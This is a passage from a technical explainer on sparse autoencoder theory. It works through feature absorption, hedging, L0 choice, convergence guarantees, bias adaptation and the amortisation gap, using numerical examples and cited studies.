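Training can also get there gradually. Change the child's atom from c to c + δp, and reduce the parent's latent from 1 to 1 − δ whenever the child is present. The reconstruction stays perfect for every δ between 0 and 1. The L1 penalty on these inputs, after allowing for the longer atom, is λ times

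(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

which falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1. So the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum: any small step towards absorption lowers the loss.

The incentive for absorption differs under other sparsity rules. An L0 penalty counts two active latents until δ reaches 1 and one after that, so the absorbed dictionary has a lower loss, but no gradient leads to it. A TopK autoencoder with k = 2 has zero error with either dictionary if these two features are the only ones. In a real autoencoder, however, many features compete for the k places, and absorption frees a place for another feature.

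Complete absorption also requires the two strengths to keep a fixed ratio. If music varies between 1 and 3 while jazz stays at 1, δ can still reach 1, but the parent's latent then varies between 0 and 2 on jazz inputs, so it usually fires but too weakly. This still lowers the L1 penalty, so the child's atom absorbs part of the parent.

Tang and colleagues prove a general theorem on absorption, but it shows less than this arithmetic because it establishes only that absorption is possible, not that it lowers the loss. They start from latents that each respond to all the narrower concepts under one parent, such as a "dog" latent that responds to every breed. They show that an encoder exists for which one breed no longer activates the "dog" latent and has its own latent instead. The proof scales down the "dog" latent's encoder weights until the breed that activates it least falls below the threshold.

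Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proved the stronger statement without assuming anything about how the data arose. The result concerns ideal dictionary learning, with an L1 penalty, unit-length atoms, a freely chosen bias, and the best possible non-negative code for every input. Take two latents whose atoms have cosine similarity cos θ. If the dictionary is optimal, then −cos θ must lie within the range of

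(z₂ − mean of z₂) / (mean of z₂)

over the inputs on which z₁ is zero. If latent 2 fires only when latent 1 does, this quantity is always −1 on those inputs, so cos θ has to be 1. In other words, an optimal dictionary cannot contain a parent and its child as separate directions. After absorption, the two latents never fire together, and the condition no longer rules the pair out. It also permits feature splitting, so a missing "dog" latent is poor evidence that the network has no general representation of dogs.

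Dorrell tested the condition on an autoencoder trained on one layer of GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on the kind of text used for training. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a single input on which the child fires without the parent can be enough to satisfy the condition. But the test can fail, and violations appeared when Dorrell ran the same autoencoder on French and German Wikipedia or on computer code. They became more common on activations from more distant layers. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words fired every time a latent for "as" or "like" did.

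Absorption also shows that finding a feature's direction is different from finding the inputs on which it is active. The absorbed "music" atom has exactly the right direction but fires on only half of the right inputs, while the "jazz" latent fires on exactly the right inputs even though its atom is 45 degrees off. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (2026) shows that neither kind of recovery implies the other in general, though they coincide under special conditions, such as when a single feature dominates the events that a latent responds to. The paper traces absorption to a sequence in which the features learned earlier change what is left to explain, but with an L1 penalty, the calculation above needs no such sequence.

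### The wrong number of active latents

Papers that compare autoencoders often plot reconstruction error against L0, as if any reasonably low L0 were equally valid. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested this assumption with synthetic features that were all perpendicular, so there was no superposition to make the task harder.

Their smallest experiment had five features in 20 dimensions, each active 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. One feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with L0 set to 2 learned all five features. With L0 set to 1.8, the atoms for the other four each took on a positive component of the correlated feature, even though training started from the correct dictionary. When the correlation was −0.4, they took on a negative component, which is strange because the opposite of a feature needn't represent anything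 in the network. When the correlation was zero, the atoms didn't mix features.

A larger experiment had 50 features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. The autoencoder found the features at an L0 of 11 and still learned many of them correctly at 18, but at 5 every latent mixed features together. Training produced these mixed latents because they lowered the error. At an L0 of 5, the learned dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary held to the same L0. A researcher who compared the two on a plot of error against L0 would therefore reject the true dictionary.

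Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that, with two perpendicular features and only one latent allowed per input, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the squared error if the features ever occur together. In their worked example, which is the music and jazz pair again, one feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both occur on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. The true atoms leave an expected error of 0.4. Tilting the "music" atom about 32 degrees towards "jazz", with the other atom fixed, reduces this to 0.15, and the absorbed atoms p and p + c reduce it to zero. The proof requires only that the features sometimes co-occur, whereas mixing in the experiments required a correlation. Biases probably explain the difference, since the autoencoders in the experiments had them and the one in the proof doesn't.

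The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that can be measured without it. They averaged the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of atoms, which should be higher if many atoms contain pieces of the same features. In the synthetic data, this average was lowest at the true L0. They also trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For both models, the average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Scores on sparse probing, which tests how well a handful of latents can classify labelled concepts, peaked at about the same L0. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

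This doesn't show that an L0 of 200 is correct, because on one Gemma layer the average was nearly flat over a wide range of higher values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the average mainly to rule out an L0 that is much too low. There may not be a single correct value. On another Gemma layer, some latents looked cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200 while others looked worse, which suggests that a shared threshold can be too strict for some latents and too loose for others. JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold, did better on the synthetic data, where a wide range of penalty weights produced an L0 close to the true 11.

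### The wrong number of latents

An autoencoder with fewer latents than there are features cannot give each feature its own latent. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that it mixes the remaining features into the latents for the ones it keeps, which they call hedging. Ideally, it would represent the features it keeps correctly and ignore the rest.

They trained autoencoders with a single latent on two perpendicular features of strength 1. The main feature was active 25% of the time, and they varied how the other depended on it:

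| Chance of the other feature when the main one is present | When it is absent | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | the main feature alone |
| 20% | 0% | the main feature plus about a quarter as much of the other |
| 20% | 10% | a positive mixture, unless the L1 penalty was high |
| 10% | 20% | the main feature minus some of the other |

Even in the independent case, the decoder's bias learned the missing feature at a strength of 0.2, the feature's average value.

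The mixing occurs because it reduces the squared error. Suppose a parent feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with its child on another 10%, and a single latent reads and writes along the same direction. If that direction is exactly the parent's, the autoencoder misses the child completely and the expected error is 0.1. The best direction contains 0.3 times as much of the child as of the parent, which lowers the expected error to 0.07. It increases the error slightly when the parent occurs alone, but this is outweighed by the reduction when both occur. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help, because the child never occurs without the parent, so including it doesn't make the latent fire more often. Dorrell reaches the same conclusion for ideal dictionary learning: if an optimal dictionary has an atom for "dog" and none for "labrador", the "dog" atom must contain some of the "labrador" direction,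 even if the two features are perpendicular.

Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but makes absorption worse, because the child then has a latent of its own. Hedging requires only that two features be correlated, as most pairs of concepts in language presumably are, whereas absorption requires one feature to imply the other. The nested groups in a Matryoshka autoencoder reduce absorption, but the small groups act like narrow autoencoders, so they hedge more. Chanin and colleagues improved the balance by adjusting how much each group's error counts, but this didn't eliminate either problem.

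One experiment measured hedging in a language model by adding 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continuing to train it alongside an unchanged copy. If the old atoms had contained parts of features that now got their own latents, they should lose those parts and shift along the directions of the new atoms. The measure of hedging was this shift minus the shift along 64 random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents, it was much larger at 4,096 latents and below, and it never reached zero. The trend with width is more convincing evidence of hedging than the values staying above zero. Ordinary drift during training is probably concentrated in the directions where activations vary most, and the new atoms are likely to lie there too, while random directions mostly don't, so drift alone could produce a positive value.

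If the dictionary is made very wide to avoid these errors, the L1 loss rewards a different one, which is giving each common combination of features its own latent. Suppose an activation is the sum of two perpendicular features, each of strength 1. The true atoms reconstruct it with latents that sum to 2, while a single atom in the activation's direction needs a latent of only 1.41. Ten features that are either on or off can form 1,023 combinations with at least one feature on, so a wide enough dictionary could have 1,023 latents where the network has ten features.

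Dorrell shows that, with enough latents, an optimal dictionary has one atom for each ray of data, meaning each direction from the bias in which activations lie. Adding a latent can lower the loss until every activation's error has a length of at most λ/2, the amount that shrinkage takes from a single feature. Even one feature can require two latents. If its strength varies along a line and is at its minimum less than half of the time, the optimal bias lies in the middle of the data, and the dictionary needs two opposite atoms to cover both sides. Other researchers have found such opposite pairs in autoencoders trained on Gemma 2, among latents that fire on 10% to 50% of inputs.

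## Does gradient descent reach the right dictionary?

Even if the true dictionary has the lowest loss, training may not find it. If the codes were known, finding it would be easy, because the squared error would then be a convex function of the dictionary, so every local minimum would be a global minimum. The same holds for the codes if the dictionary is known. But an autoencoder has to learn both, and the error isn't convex in the two together. For example, let the dictionary and the code each be a single number, D and z, with the loss (1 − Dz)². The loss is 0 when both are 1 and when both are −1, but it is 1 at the midpoint, where both are 0. The gradient is also zero there, so training that started at that point would never move.

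### Guarantees for older methods

One way around this is to start close to the answer. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, proved that a simple alternating method then converges. Each round has two steps:

1. Multiply each activation by the transpose of the current dictionary, and set every entry below a threshold to zero. The result is the code.
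2. Hold the codes fixed and move the dictionary in roughly the direction that reduces the squared error.

The first step is almost a JumpReLU encoder whose weights are tied to the decoder. When the dictionary is nearly correct, this step almost always identifies the right active features, with the right signs. The second step then moves the dictionary in nearly the direction it would take if the true codes were known, in which case the problem would be convex and easy. On average, each atom moves a fixed fraction of the way towards its feature, apart from a small error caused by the other active features. The distance therefore shrinks geometrically to a floor of order √(k/d), where k is the number of active features. A more elaborate update removes nearly all of this floor.

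Each atom must start very close to its feature, within a small constant times 1/log d. For d = 768, this would require a cosine similarity of about 0.99 even if the constant were 1. The best of 4,096 random directions typically reaches only about 0.13 with a given feature. Arora and colleagues also give a method for finding a good starting point. It takes two samples, weights the rest of the data by how much each point resembles both, and checks for a single dominant direction in the result.

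The other conditions don't fit language models well either. Active coefficients must average zero, but an autoencoder's active latents are always positive. Any two features must appear together about as often as chance predicts, but "music" and "jazz" appear together more often than that. And k can be at most a small constant times 1/(coherence × log d). For the earlier dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, this limit is at most 4.6 times the constant, while an autoencoder might use 40 active latents. Arora and colleagues remark that even in practice, alternating methods don't seem to work much beyond this limit.

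Bai, Jiang and Sun (2018), in *Subgradient Descent Learns Orthogonal Dictionaries*, showed that subgradient descent from random starts recovers the whole dictionary if the features are mutually perpendicular and each one switches on independently, with a Gaussian coefficient when it is on. Their method searches for one unit-length direction q at a time by minimising the average of |q · x| over the data, then repeats the search from new random starts to find the other features.

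A small example shows why this works. Suppose the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and exactly one is active at a time, at strength 1. The average of |q · x| is 0.5 if q points along either feature and 0.71 if it points halfway between them. From any start other than the exact midpoint, the average falls steadily as q turns towards the nearer feature. The method fails when the features are in superposition. With three features 120 degrees apart, again active one at a time, the average is 0.67 along a feature but only 0.58 at 30 degrees from one, so the method would settle on directions that match none of the features.

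The first guarantee allows superposition but requires a good initialization, and the second works from a random initialization only if there is no superposition. Modern sparse autoencoders are initialized randomly and, if the usual hypothesis is right, must also deal with superposition. They also learn the encoder and decoder together, and all the atoms at once, which neither analysis covers.

### Bias adaptation

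Chen and colleagues proved a guarantee that covers both a random start and superposition, but it needs strong assumptions. Their method, bias adaptation, controls how often each latent fires by adjusting its bias instead of penalising active latents. The bias is the number added to a latent's input before the nonlinearity, and lowering it makes the latent fire less often.

The practical version, Group Bias Adaptation, is the method mentioned earlier that gives each group of latents its own target firing rate. All biases start at zero, and training then repeats the following steps:

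1. Scale a batch of activations to length one, and use the squared reconstruction error to update everything except the latents' biases.
2. Record how often each latent fires and the largest input it receives, with its bias included.
3. After enough data, lower the bias of every latent that fires more often than its target. The reduction is 1% of that latent's largest input.
4. Raise the bias of every latent that fires on less than about one input in a million. The increase is 1% of the average largest input in its group.

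The algorithm subtracts only 1% of the largest input so that the change is gradual. Subtracting all of it would stop a latent from firing on any of the recorded data. The fourth step uses the group average because a dead latent has no positive input of its own to set the scale. The algorithm also keeps every bias between −1 and 0. Without the lower limit, if a latent had learned a feature more common than its target, its bias would keep falling until the latent stopped firing.

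The algorithm does not adjust a latent whose firing rate is between one in a million and its target. The target is therefore closer to an upper limit, so a latent with a target of 10% can settle at 0.1%.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers a simplified version with one group. In the form given in the main text of the conference paper, it assumes that:

- the feature directions are random, with independent Gaussian entries;
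- each activation is an exact sum of s features, chosen at random and equally strong, so all features are about equally common;
- every latent has the same fixed negative bias, which makes it fire on a share p of inputs at the start;
- the autoencoder multiplies its output by a scale that shrinks towards zero;
- training changes only the directions of the latents, and uses a smooth version of ReLU;
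- the number of latents, m, is at least about n(1/p)^s.

If p is also in a suitable range, then with high probability every feature has at least one latent whose cosine similarity with it approaches 1 as n grows. This takes a constant number of steps, regardless of the number of features.

Ignoring small corrections, p ranges from 1/n to the smallest of n^(−(1 + 1/s)/2), n^(−2/s) and d/n. With 384 features in 100 dimensions and s = 3, this is roughly 0.3% to 1.9%. The range is empty when s is 1 or 2, even though inputs with fewer active features should be easier. This is presumably a limitation of the proof, not the algorithm.

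A more general version in the appendix allows features to differ in strength and frequency, but no feature can be much rarer than the most common one. Although the theorem is meant to be about bias adaptation, both versions keep the bias fixed throughout.

### How the proof works

In the proof, the latents start as random directions. Most have little to do with any feature, but if there are enough of them, some will happen to point unusually close to one. On the proof's scale, the inner product between a random latent and a given feature approximately follows a standard normal distribution. If there are m/n latents for each feature, the best one has an inner product of about √(2 ln(m/n)) with that feature. Its inner products with all the other features are, with high probability, below about 2√(ln n). The best latent's inner product with its own feature is therefore clearly the largest once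 m is well above n³.

The lucky latent must also respond to its feature. Let h be the feature's coefficient in the activation, which is 1/√s when all s features are equally strong. The feature then contributes h times the inner product to the latent's input. To overcome a bias of −B without help from other features, the inner product must be at least B/h. The probability of such a draw is roughly exp(−B²/2h²). Since p is itself roughly exp(−B²/2), this probability is p^(1/h²). Each feature therefore needs about (1/p)^(1/h²) random latents, which gives the theorem's bound on the width:

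m ≥ n(1/p)^(1/h²)

Next, the proof must track how often a latent fires as its direction changes. At the start, a latent's input is Gaussian and centred on the bias, because the features are Gaussian. After an update, the latent's direction depends on the features, so this argument no longer applies directly. But each step reveals only a little about the features, so the proof can separate out that part and treat the rest as fresh Gaussian noise. As long as the number of steps is far below d and n, the inputs stay nearly Gaussian and the fixed bias keeps the firing rate predictable.

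The last part shows that the lucky latent improves quickly. Because the output scale is close to zero, the autoencoder reconstructs almost nothing, so the error is almost the whole activation. The update therefore pulls each latent towards a weighted average of the inputs on which it fires. A lucky latent fires more often when its feature is present, so this average contains more of the feature than the latent did, and the updated latent fires on the feature even more reliably.

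Let α be the cosine similarity between the latent and its feature, and let f be the feature's frequency. Leaving out noise and some constants, the proof shows that

1/α(new) ≤ 1 + (p/(f·d)) × 1/α(old)

Suppose d is 10,000, p is ten times f, and α starts at 0.01. The right-hand side is 1.1 after one step and 1.001 after two, so α rises to at least 0.91 and then at least 0.999. This is why the number of steps can stay constant while the number of features grows.

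### Matching a latent's firing rate to a feature

The same inequality explains why a latent's firing rate affects which features it can learn. Inputs that contain the feature pull the latent towards it. The other inputs on which the latent fires point in many directions and mostly cancel, but they all resemble the latent's current direction, so their average tends to keep the latent where it is. If p is much higher than f, these inputs dominate and the latent stays close to its random start. A higher dimension makes the feature's pull relatively stronger, so p can exceed f by a larger factor before the other inputs dominate.

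A firing rate that is too low causes different problems. Fewer random latents respond to the feature to begin with. The practical algorithm also lowers the bias of a latent whose target rate is below f whenever that latent fires on every input containing the feature.

Chen and colleagues call this matching "neuron resonance", and summarise the suitable range as

f ≲ p ≲ min(√f, d·f)

up to logarithmic factors. The analogy with resonance is a little misleading because the range isn't centred on the feature's frequency. It starts near f and extends well above it. In simulations with 128 features, a wide range of firing rates above f worked. With 65,536 features and fewer than 256 dimensions, the range was much narrower, and its upper end rose with the dimension, as the theory predicts.

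The narrow case begins when d falls below about √n. Chen and colleagues expect language models to meet this condition because they have far more features than dimensions, but the number of features must exceed roughly the square of the number of dimensions. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model whose activations have 1,536 dimensions, n would have to exceed about 2.4 million. Whether the model has that many features is unknown.

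### Hundreds of millions of latents, or a thousand?

The theorem's most unrealistic requirement is the width. In one of the simulations, there were 384 features in 100 dimensions, three equally strong features were active at a time, and p was 0.01. Here h² = 1/3, so the bound is

384 × 100³ ≈ 3.8 × 10⁸ latents

The autoencoder in the simulation had 1,024 latents. The rough approximation p ≈ exp(−B²/2) accounts for part of the difference. With exact Gaussian probabilities, the argument about lucky latents gives about 1.4 × 10⁷, still more than 13,000 times the number used.

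Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the vanishing output scale. It makes the proof manageable because each latent learns independently of the others. But thousands of latents can then learn the same feature, and every feature needs its own lucky latent. In a real autoencoder, once a latent has learned a feature, the reconstruction includes that feature and the remaining error doesn't. Training then does little to push other latents towards it, and they can move towards features that are still missing. Chen and colleagues give this explanation and leave a theory that includes the interaction between latents as an open problem.

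The theory better predicts how the required width changes. In simulations, the width grew roughly exponentially with the number of active features, as the bound implies. If a language model had 40 equally strong active features, with a firing rate of 0.1%, the bound would be 10¹²⁰ latents per feature. But a feature needs far fewer latents if it sometimes dominates an activation. Raising h to 0.9 in the example above reduces the bound from 3.8 × 10⁸ to about 113,000.

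Another simulation relaxed the assumption that features are equally common by making half of them rarer than the other half. With one group of latents, recovery dropped sharply once the rare features were less than about 0.3 times as frequent as the common ones. With several groups, the autoencoder still learned a good share of the rare features when this ratio was below 0.1. In the preprint, Chen and colleagues also varied the strength of the features, and grouping gave no clear advantage in that case.

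### Results on language models

The main experiments trained autoencoders with about 66,000 latents on three layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, using about 100 million tokens of code or Wikipedia text. At the same sparsity, Group Bias Adaptation had about the same reconstruction error as TopK. It had a lower error than both an L1 autoencoder and the version with only one group.

These results depended on JumpReLU. With ordinary ReLU, the grouped method had a markedly worse trade-off between error and sparsity, because lowering a bias also weakened every active latent, and the autoencoder needed more latents to compensate. JumpReLU doesn't satisfy the theorem's smoothness conditions, so the guarantee doesn't cover the version that produced the good results, which also used a different number of groups.

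Chen and colleagues also trained each method from six random starts and checked how many latents had a close match in another run, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Their results for the grouped method and TopK were:

| Latents compared, ranked by largest activation | Group Bias Adaptation | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 3.66% | 3.17% |
| Top 25% | 1.46% | 1.27% |
| Top 50% | 0.73% | 0.63% |
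| All | 0.37% | 0.32% |

The grouped method has a higher match percentage in every row, but the rows aren't independent evidence. Each row's percentages correspond to about 240 matching latents for the grouped method and 210 for TopK, so nearly all the matches are in the top 10%, and the grouped method's advantage is about 30 latents out of 66,000. More than 99% of the grouped method's latents had no close match.

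The L1 autoencoder was more consistent than either. The preprint compares the methods on the top 0.3% and top 0.05% of latents, ranked either by largest activation or by how far that activation stands out from the latent's usual values. Chen and colleagues report that L1 beat the grouped method in three of these four comparisons. The exception was the top 0.05% by largest activation, which is only about 30 latents.

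The conference version adds a comparison on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The grouped autoencoder explained 90.2% of the variance with 309 active latents per input, while a TopK autoencoder explained 85.9% with 334 and a standard L1 autoencoder explained 81.6% with 469. The grouped autoencoder also had the lowest absorption score of the seven autoencoders and the largest share of live latents, at 97%. But it was slightly behind the rest on sparse probing, and well behind Matryoshka and BatchTopK on a test of whether removing latents affects only the intended concept. It came first on four of nine measures.

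### Is it tuning-free?

The preprint calls the grouped method "tuning-free", but the conference version's "nearly tuning-free" is more accurate. Chen and colleagues found that error and sparsity were fairly stable with ten or more groups and a highest target of 50%. They recommend 50% because a random latent with zero bias fires about half the time, and they suggest a lowest target between 0.1% and 0.01%. A user can follow these rules without a separate search for each dataset.

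But the choice of targets still matters. Setting the highest target to 5% increased the reconstruction error on Qwen. In a synthetic test with 128 features in 42 dimensions, three features were active on half of the inputs and 20 on the other half. The grouped method recovered every feature at a cosine similarity above 0.9 when the targets ranged from 50% down to 0.1%, but only 3.9% of the features when the targets were badly chosen.

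In the same test, TopK recovered 98.4% of the features with k = 20, but only 24.2% with k = 30 and 23.4% with k = 50. This supports the claim that using a range of targets is safer than guessing k. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to TopK, because an average of 11.5 features were active and Chen and colleagues didn't try any k below 20.

The recommended settings also don't let the user choose L0 directly. With ten groups whose targets range from 50% to 0.1%, the average target is about 10%, which would allow roughly 6,600 of 66,000 latents to be active at once. The autoencoder on Gemma used 309. Its sparsity was therefore largely a result of training, and nothing guarantees that training stops at the right L0. The user must still choose the dictionary size and learning rate, so the method seems to replace one sensitive setting with several less sensitive ones.

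### Can training get stuck?

While the convergence theorem describes when training succeeds, Tang and colleagues studied where it might stop too early. They proved that the approximate loss from their earlier result, which counts only inputs with a single active feature, is piecewise biconvex. The loss is convex in the decoder when the encoder is fixed, and convex in the encoder when the decoder is fixed and each feature keeps activating the same set of latents. A new piece begins when a change in the encoder turns a latent on or off for some feature.

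A partial optimum is a point where changing only the encoder or only the decoder, within the same piece, cannot lower the loss. Tang and colleagues give an example with two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents, only the larger of which can be active. The first latent responds to both features at strength 1, and its atom is (0.5, 0.5). The second latent is dead, with all its weights at zero.

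Both features then have the same reconstruction, (0.5, 0.5). The squared error for each is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the total loss is 1 if the features are weighted equally. Using a separate latent for each feature would reduce the loss to zero.

An autoencoder with a single live latent cannot have a loss below 1, because all its reconstructions lie along one direction. If the unit vector in that direction is (u₁, u₂), the smallest errors for the two features are 1 − u₁² and 1 − u₂². These add to 2 − (u₁² + u₂²), which is always 1. A latent dedicated entirely to the first feature therefore has the same loss as one shared between the two, so with one latent dead, separating the features does not lower the loss.

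Suppose there are at least as many latents as features and each feature activates exactly one latent. If two features share a latent, at least one other latent must be dead. The dead latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it receives no gradient and can't learn to represent one of the two features.

Not every such arrangement of shared latents that an encoder can produce has a partial optimum of this kind, contrary to what Tang and colleagues claim. Their proof shows only that the gradient for a latent's encoder weights is zero along the direction of those weights, not in every direction. For example, when three equally weighted features have cosine similarities of 0.5, 0 and −0.5, there is no partial optimum in which all three share one latent. The two-feature example is still correct.

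They also say that gradient descent can become trapped at these points, but a partial optimum doesn't prove this. By definition, changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't lower the loss at a partial optimum, but training changes both at once. The one-number example at the start of this section has a partial optimum when D and z are both zero. Changing either one alone leaves the loss at 1, but raising both to 0.1 lowers it to 0.98.

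The activation function determines whether gradient descent can get stuck in the two-feature example. If only the latent with the larger response can be active, the point is a true local minimum. A small change to the dead latent leaves it inactive, since the first latent still responds more strongly to both features, and the loss can't fall below 1. With ordinary ReLU, the same point is still a partial optimum but not a local minimum. Changing the dead latent's encoder weights and atom both to (0.1, −0.1) makes it fire weakly on the first feature and lowers the total loss to about 0.98, and gradient descent can keep lowering it from there.

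Even a true local minimum affects only the training runs that come near it. The theory doesn't predict how often this happens, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee about where gradient-based training ends up. The theory explains why latents might stay dead, but not why they die in the first place.

Their evidence from a language model comes from resampling, which gives dead latents new weights pointing towards inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. They trained autoencoders with 131,072 latents on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B for 30,000 steps, with and without resampling after step 5,000. Resampling lowered the final loss, which they interpret as escape from spurious minima. But reviving dead latents gives the autoencoder more capacity, so the loss would probably fall whatever the reason they were dead. The experiment shows that dead latents can be worth reviving,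 but it doesn't show that the original run was stuck in a local minimum or that the revived latents correspond to true features.

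## Can a one-layer encoder find the right codes?

Even with the correct dictionary, finding the code for an activation requires searching for the set of active latents. Once that set is known, ordinary least squares gives their strengths. There are far too many candidate sets to try them all, and the problem is NP-hard in general, so researchers don't expect to find an algorithm that is both exact and fast for every dictionary.

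A sparse autoencoder learns one encoder and applies it to every input instead of searching for the best code each time. Researchers call this amortised inference because the work of training is spread over all later inputs. The amortisation gap is how much worse the encoder's codes are than the best codes for the same dictionary. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that this gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return the best code for each input.

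An encoder with one matrix and one threshold computes each latent from a single weighted sum of the activation. That sum is the same whether or not another latent already accounts for the activation. TopK compares latents with each other, but only by size.

### A misleading pair of atoms

Suppose the dictionary has three atoms: "cat" is (1, 0, 0), "dog" is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "question" is (0, 0, 1). "Cat" and "dog" have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and "question" is perpendicular to both. A question about a cat might have "cat" at strength 2 and "question" at strength 1, so the activation is (2, 0, 1).

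If the encoder uses the atoms themselves as weights, the three latents receive 2, 1.6 and 1. TopK with k = 2 then picks "cat" and "dog". A shared threshold doesn't help, because any threshold low enough for "question" also lets "dog" through.

Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids this mistake by choosing one atom at a time:

1. Start with a residual equal to the whole activation.
2. Choose the atom that overlaps most with the residual.
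3. Refit the strengths of all the chosen atoms by least squares, and subtract their sum from the activation to get a new residual.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are k atoms.

Here it first chooses "cat" at strength 2. The residual is then (0, 0, 1), which doesn't overlap with "dog", so the next choice is "question" and the code is exactly right. Plain matching pursuit skips the refit and subtracts only the newest atom's contribution.

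Iterative soft thresholding adjusts all the latents together. It starts with every latent at zero and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the current error, x − Dz.
2. Add to each latent a fraction η of its atom's overlap with the error.
3. Subtract ηλ/2 from each latent and set any negative ones to zero.

If η is small enough, this procedure minimises the L1 loss for one input with the dictionary fixed. With η = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the first round gives (0.95, 0.75, 0.45). This round is a one-layer encoder, and it wrongly activates "dog". The "dog" activation falls to 0.29 after ten rounds and to zero after 28. The code approaches (1.9, 0, 0.9), which is correct apart from the usual shrinkage. Experiments often use a faster version, FISTA.

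Both methods can also fail. Suppose the features (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are both active at strength 1, and the dictionary also contains (0.67, 0.67, 0.33). This third atom has an overlap of 1.33 with the activation, compared with 1 for each correct atom. Orthogonal matching pursuit selects it first, so it can't find the right code in two steps. Iterative thresholding with λ = 0.2 ends at the code (0.7, 0.7, 0.3), which gives the correct atoms most of the weight but wrongly leaves the third latent active.

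A classical guarantee, due to Tropp and restated in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), rules out such cases. Let μ₁(k) be the largest total absolute overlap between one atom and any k others. Orthogonal matching pursuit finds the exact code whenever

μ₁(k) + μ₁(k − 1) < 1

Like the coherence test, this is very pessimistic. For 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, μ₁(40) is above 4.

### The amortisation gap

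The encoder in the cat example would get every code right if it measured "dog" along (0, 1.67, 0), which is perpendicular to the other two atoms, and its "cat" weights were adjusted to match. This is possible only because there are no more atoms than dimensions.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that under superposition, a one-layer encoder must get some codes wrong, whatever its weights. The proof assumes n features in d dimensions, with n > d, and that any combination of up to k features can occur, where k is at least 2. It also assumes the restricted isometry property and that d is at least k log(n/k), so that an ideal search could recover the codes.

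For the proof, suppose that a ReLU encoder recovers every non-negative code. Let Wᵢⱼ be the input that latent j receives when only feature i is active, at strength 1.

- When feature i is active alone, latent i must be 1 and the others must be zero, so Wᵢᵢ = 1 and no other Wᵢⱼ is positive.
- When features i and j are both active at strength 1, latent j receives Wⱼⱼ + Wᵢⱼ. This must still equal 1, so Wᵢⱼ = 0.
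- W is therefore the n × n identity matrix, which has rank n. But the features reach the latents through a d-dimensional activation, so W has rank at most d, which is a contradiction.

Adding a bias doesn't help. If the strengths vary, the argument also covers TopK and JumpReLU, since they pass active values through unchanged.

The theorem shows that a gap exists, but not how large it is. O'Neill and colleagues stress that the theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible code. If two features never occur together, Wᵢⱼ can be negative, which is how the earlier autoencoder fitted three features into two dimensions. Approximate recovery is also easier. *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (Arpit, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) showed that a one-layer encoder comes close to the true code if its weight vectors are nearly perpendicular and the code is sparse enough. The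 argument doesn't apply to encoders with several steps, because the rank limit is for a single linear map.

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) trained autoencoders on synthetic data, then kept their dictionaries and replaced their encoders with FISTA. The data had 3,072 features in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active at a time. One ReLU autoencoder learned atoms whose cosine similarity to the true features averaged 0.983. Its encoder's coefficients had a correlation of 0.833 with the true ones, and FISTA raised this to 0.975. For TopK, the correlation rose from 0.862 to 0.947. So an encoder can lose a good deal of information even when the dictionary is almost perfect.

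A better search can't make up for a bad dictionary, though. With about 9,000 features, the TopK atoms had an average similarity of only 0.227 to the true ones, and the correlation was 0.048 with either method. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) also found that FISTA was nearly perfect with the true dictionary for up to 10,000 features, but made little difference with dictionaries that autoencoders had learned.

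In *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, Sun, Wang and Hu (2026) attribute absorption, feature splitting and dead latents to amortised inference, and report that all three became less severe when they relied on it less. But amortised inference can't be the only cause of absorption, because Dorrell's theorem shows that absorption can occur even with the best possible code for every input.

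### Bounds on the error

*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders*, which Fumero presented at an ICLR 2026 workshop, gives upper and lower bounds on the error in the code. Both bounds matter even when the dictionary and the reconstruction are perfect.

The upper bound depends on the dictionary's coherence and on how sparse the codes are. For example, if an encoder uses the atoms as weights, the input to each latent differs from the correct value by at most the coherence times the total strength of the other active features.

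The lower bound on a code's error comes from how much the code changes when it is decoded and encoded again. Decoding a correct code gives back the original activation, and encoding that activation must give the same code, so a code that changes is wrong. If decoding and re-encoding can magnify the difference between two codes by at most a factor L, the error is at least the size of the change divided by L.

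In the cat example, an encoder with ReLU alone gives (2, 1.6, 1). Decoding and re-encoding changes this to (3.28, 3.2, 1), so the code must be wrong. A stable code, which re-encoding leaves unchanged, can also be wrong, as (1.5, 0, 0) is in the earlier example with three features 120 degrees apart. The work also proposes a training penalty that encourages stable codes. The penalty improved latent recovery in the work's experiments, but it addresses only one source of error.

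### From synthetic data to language models

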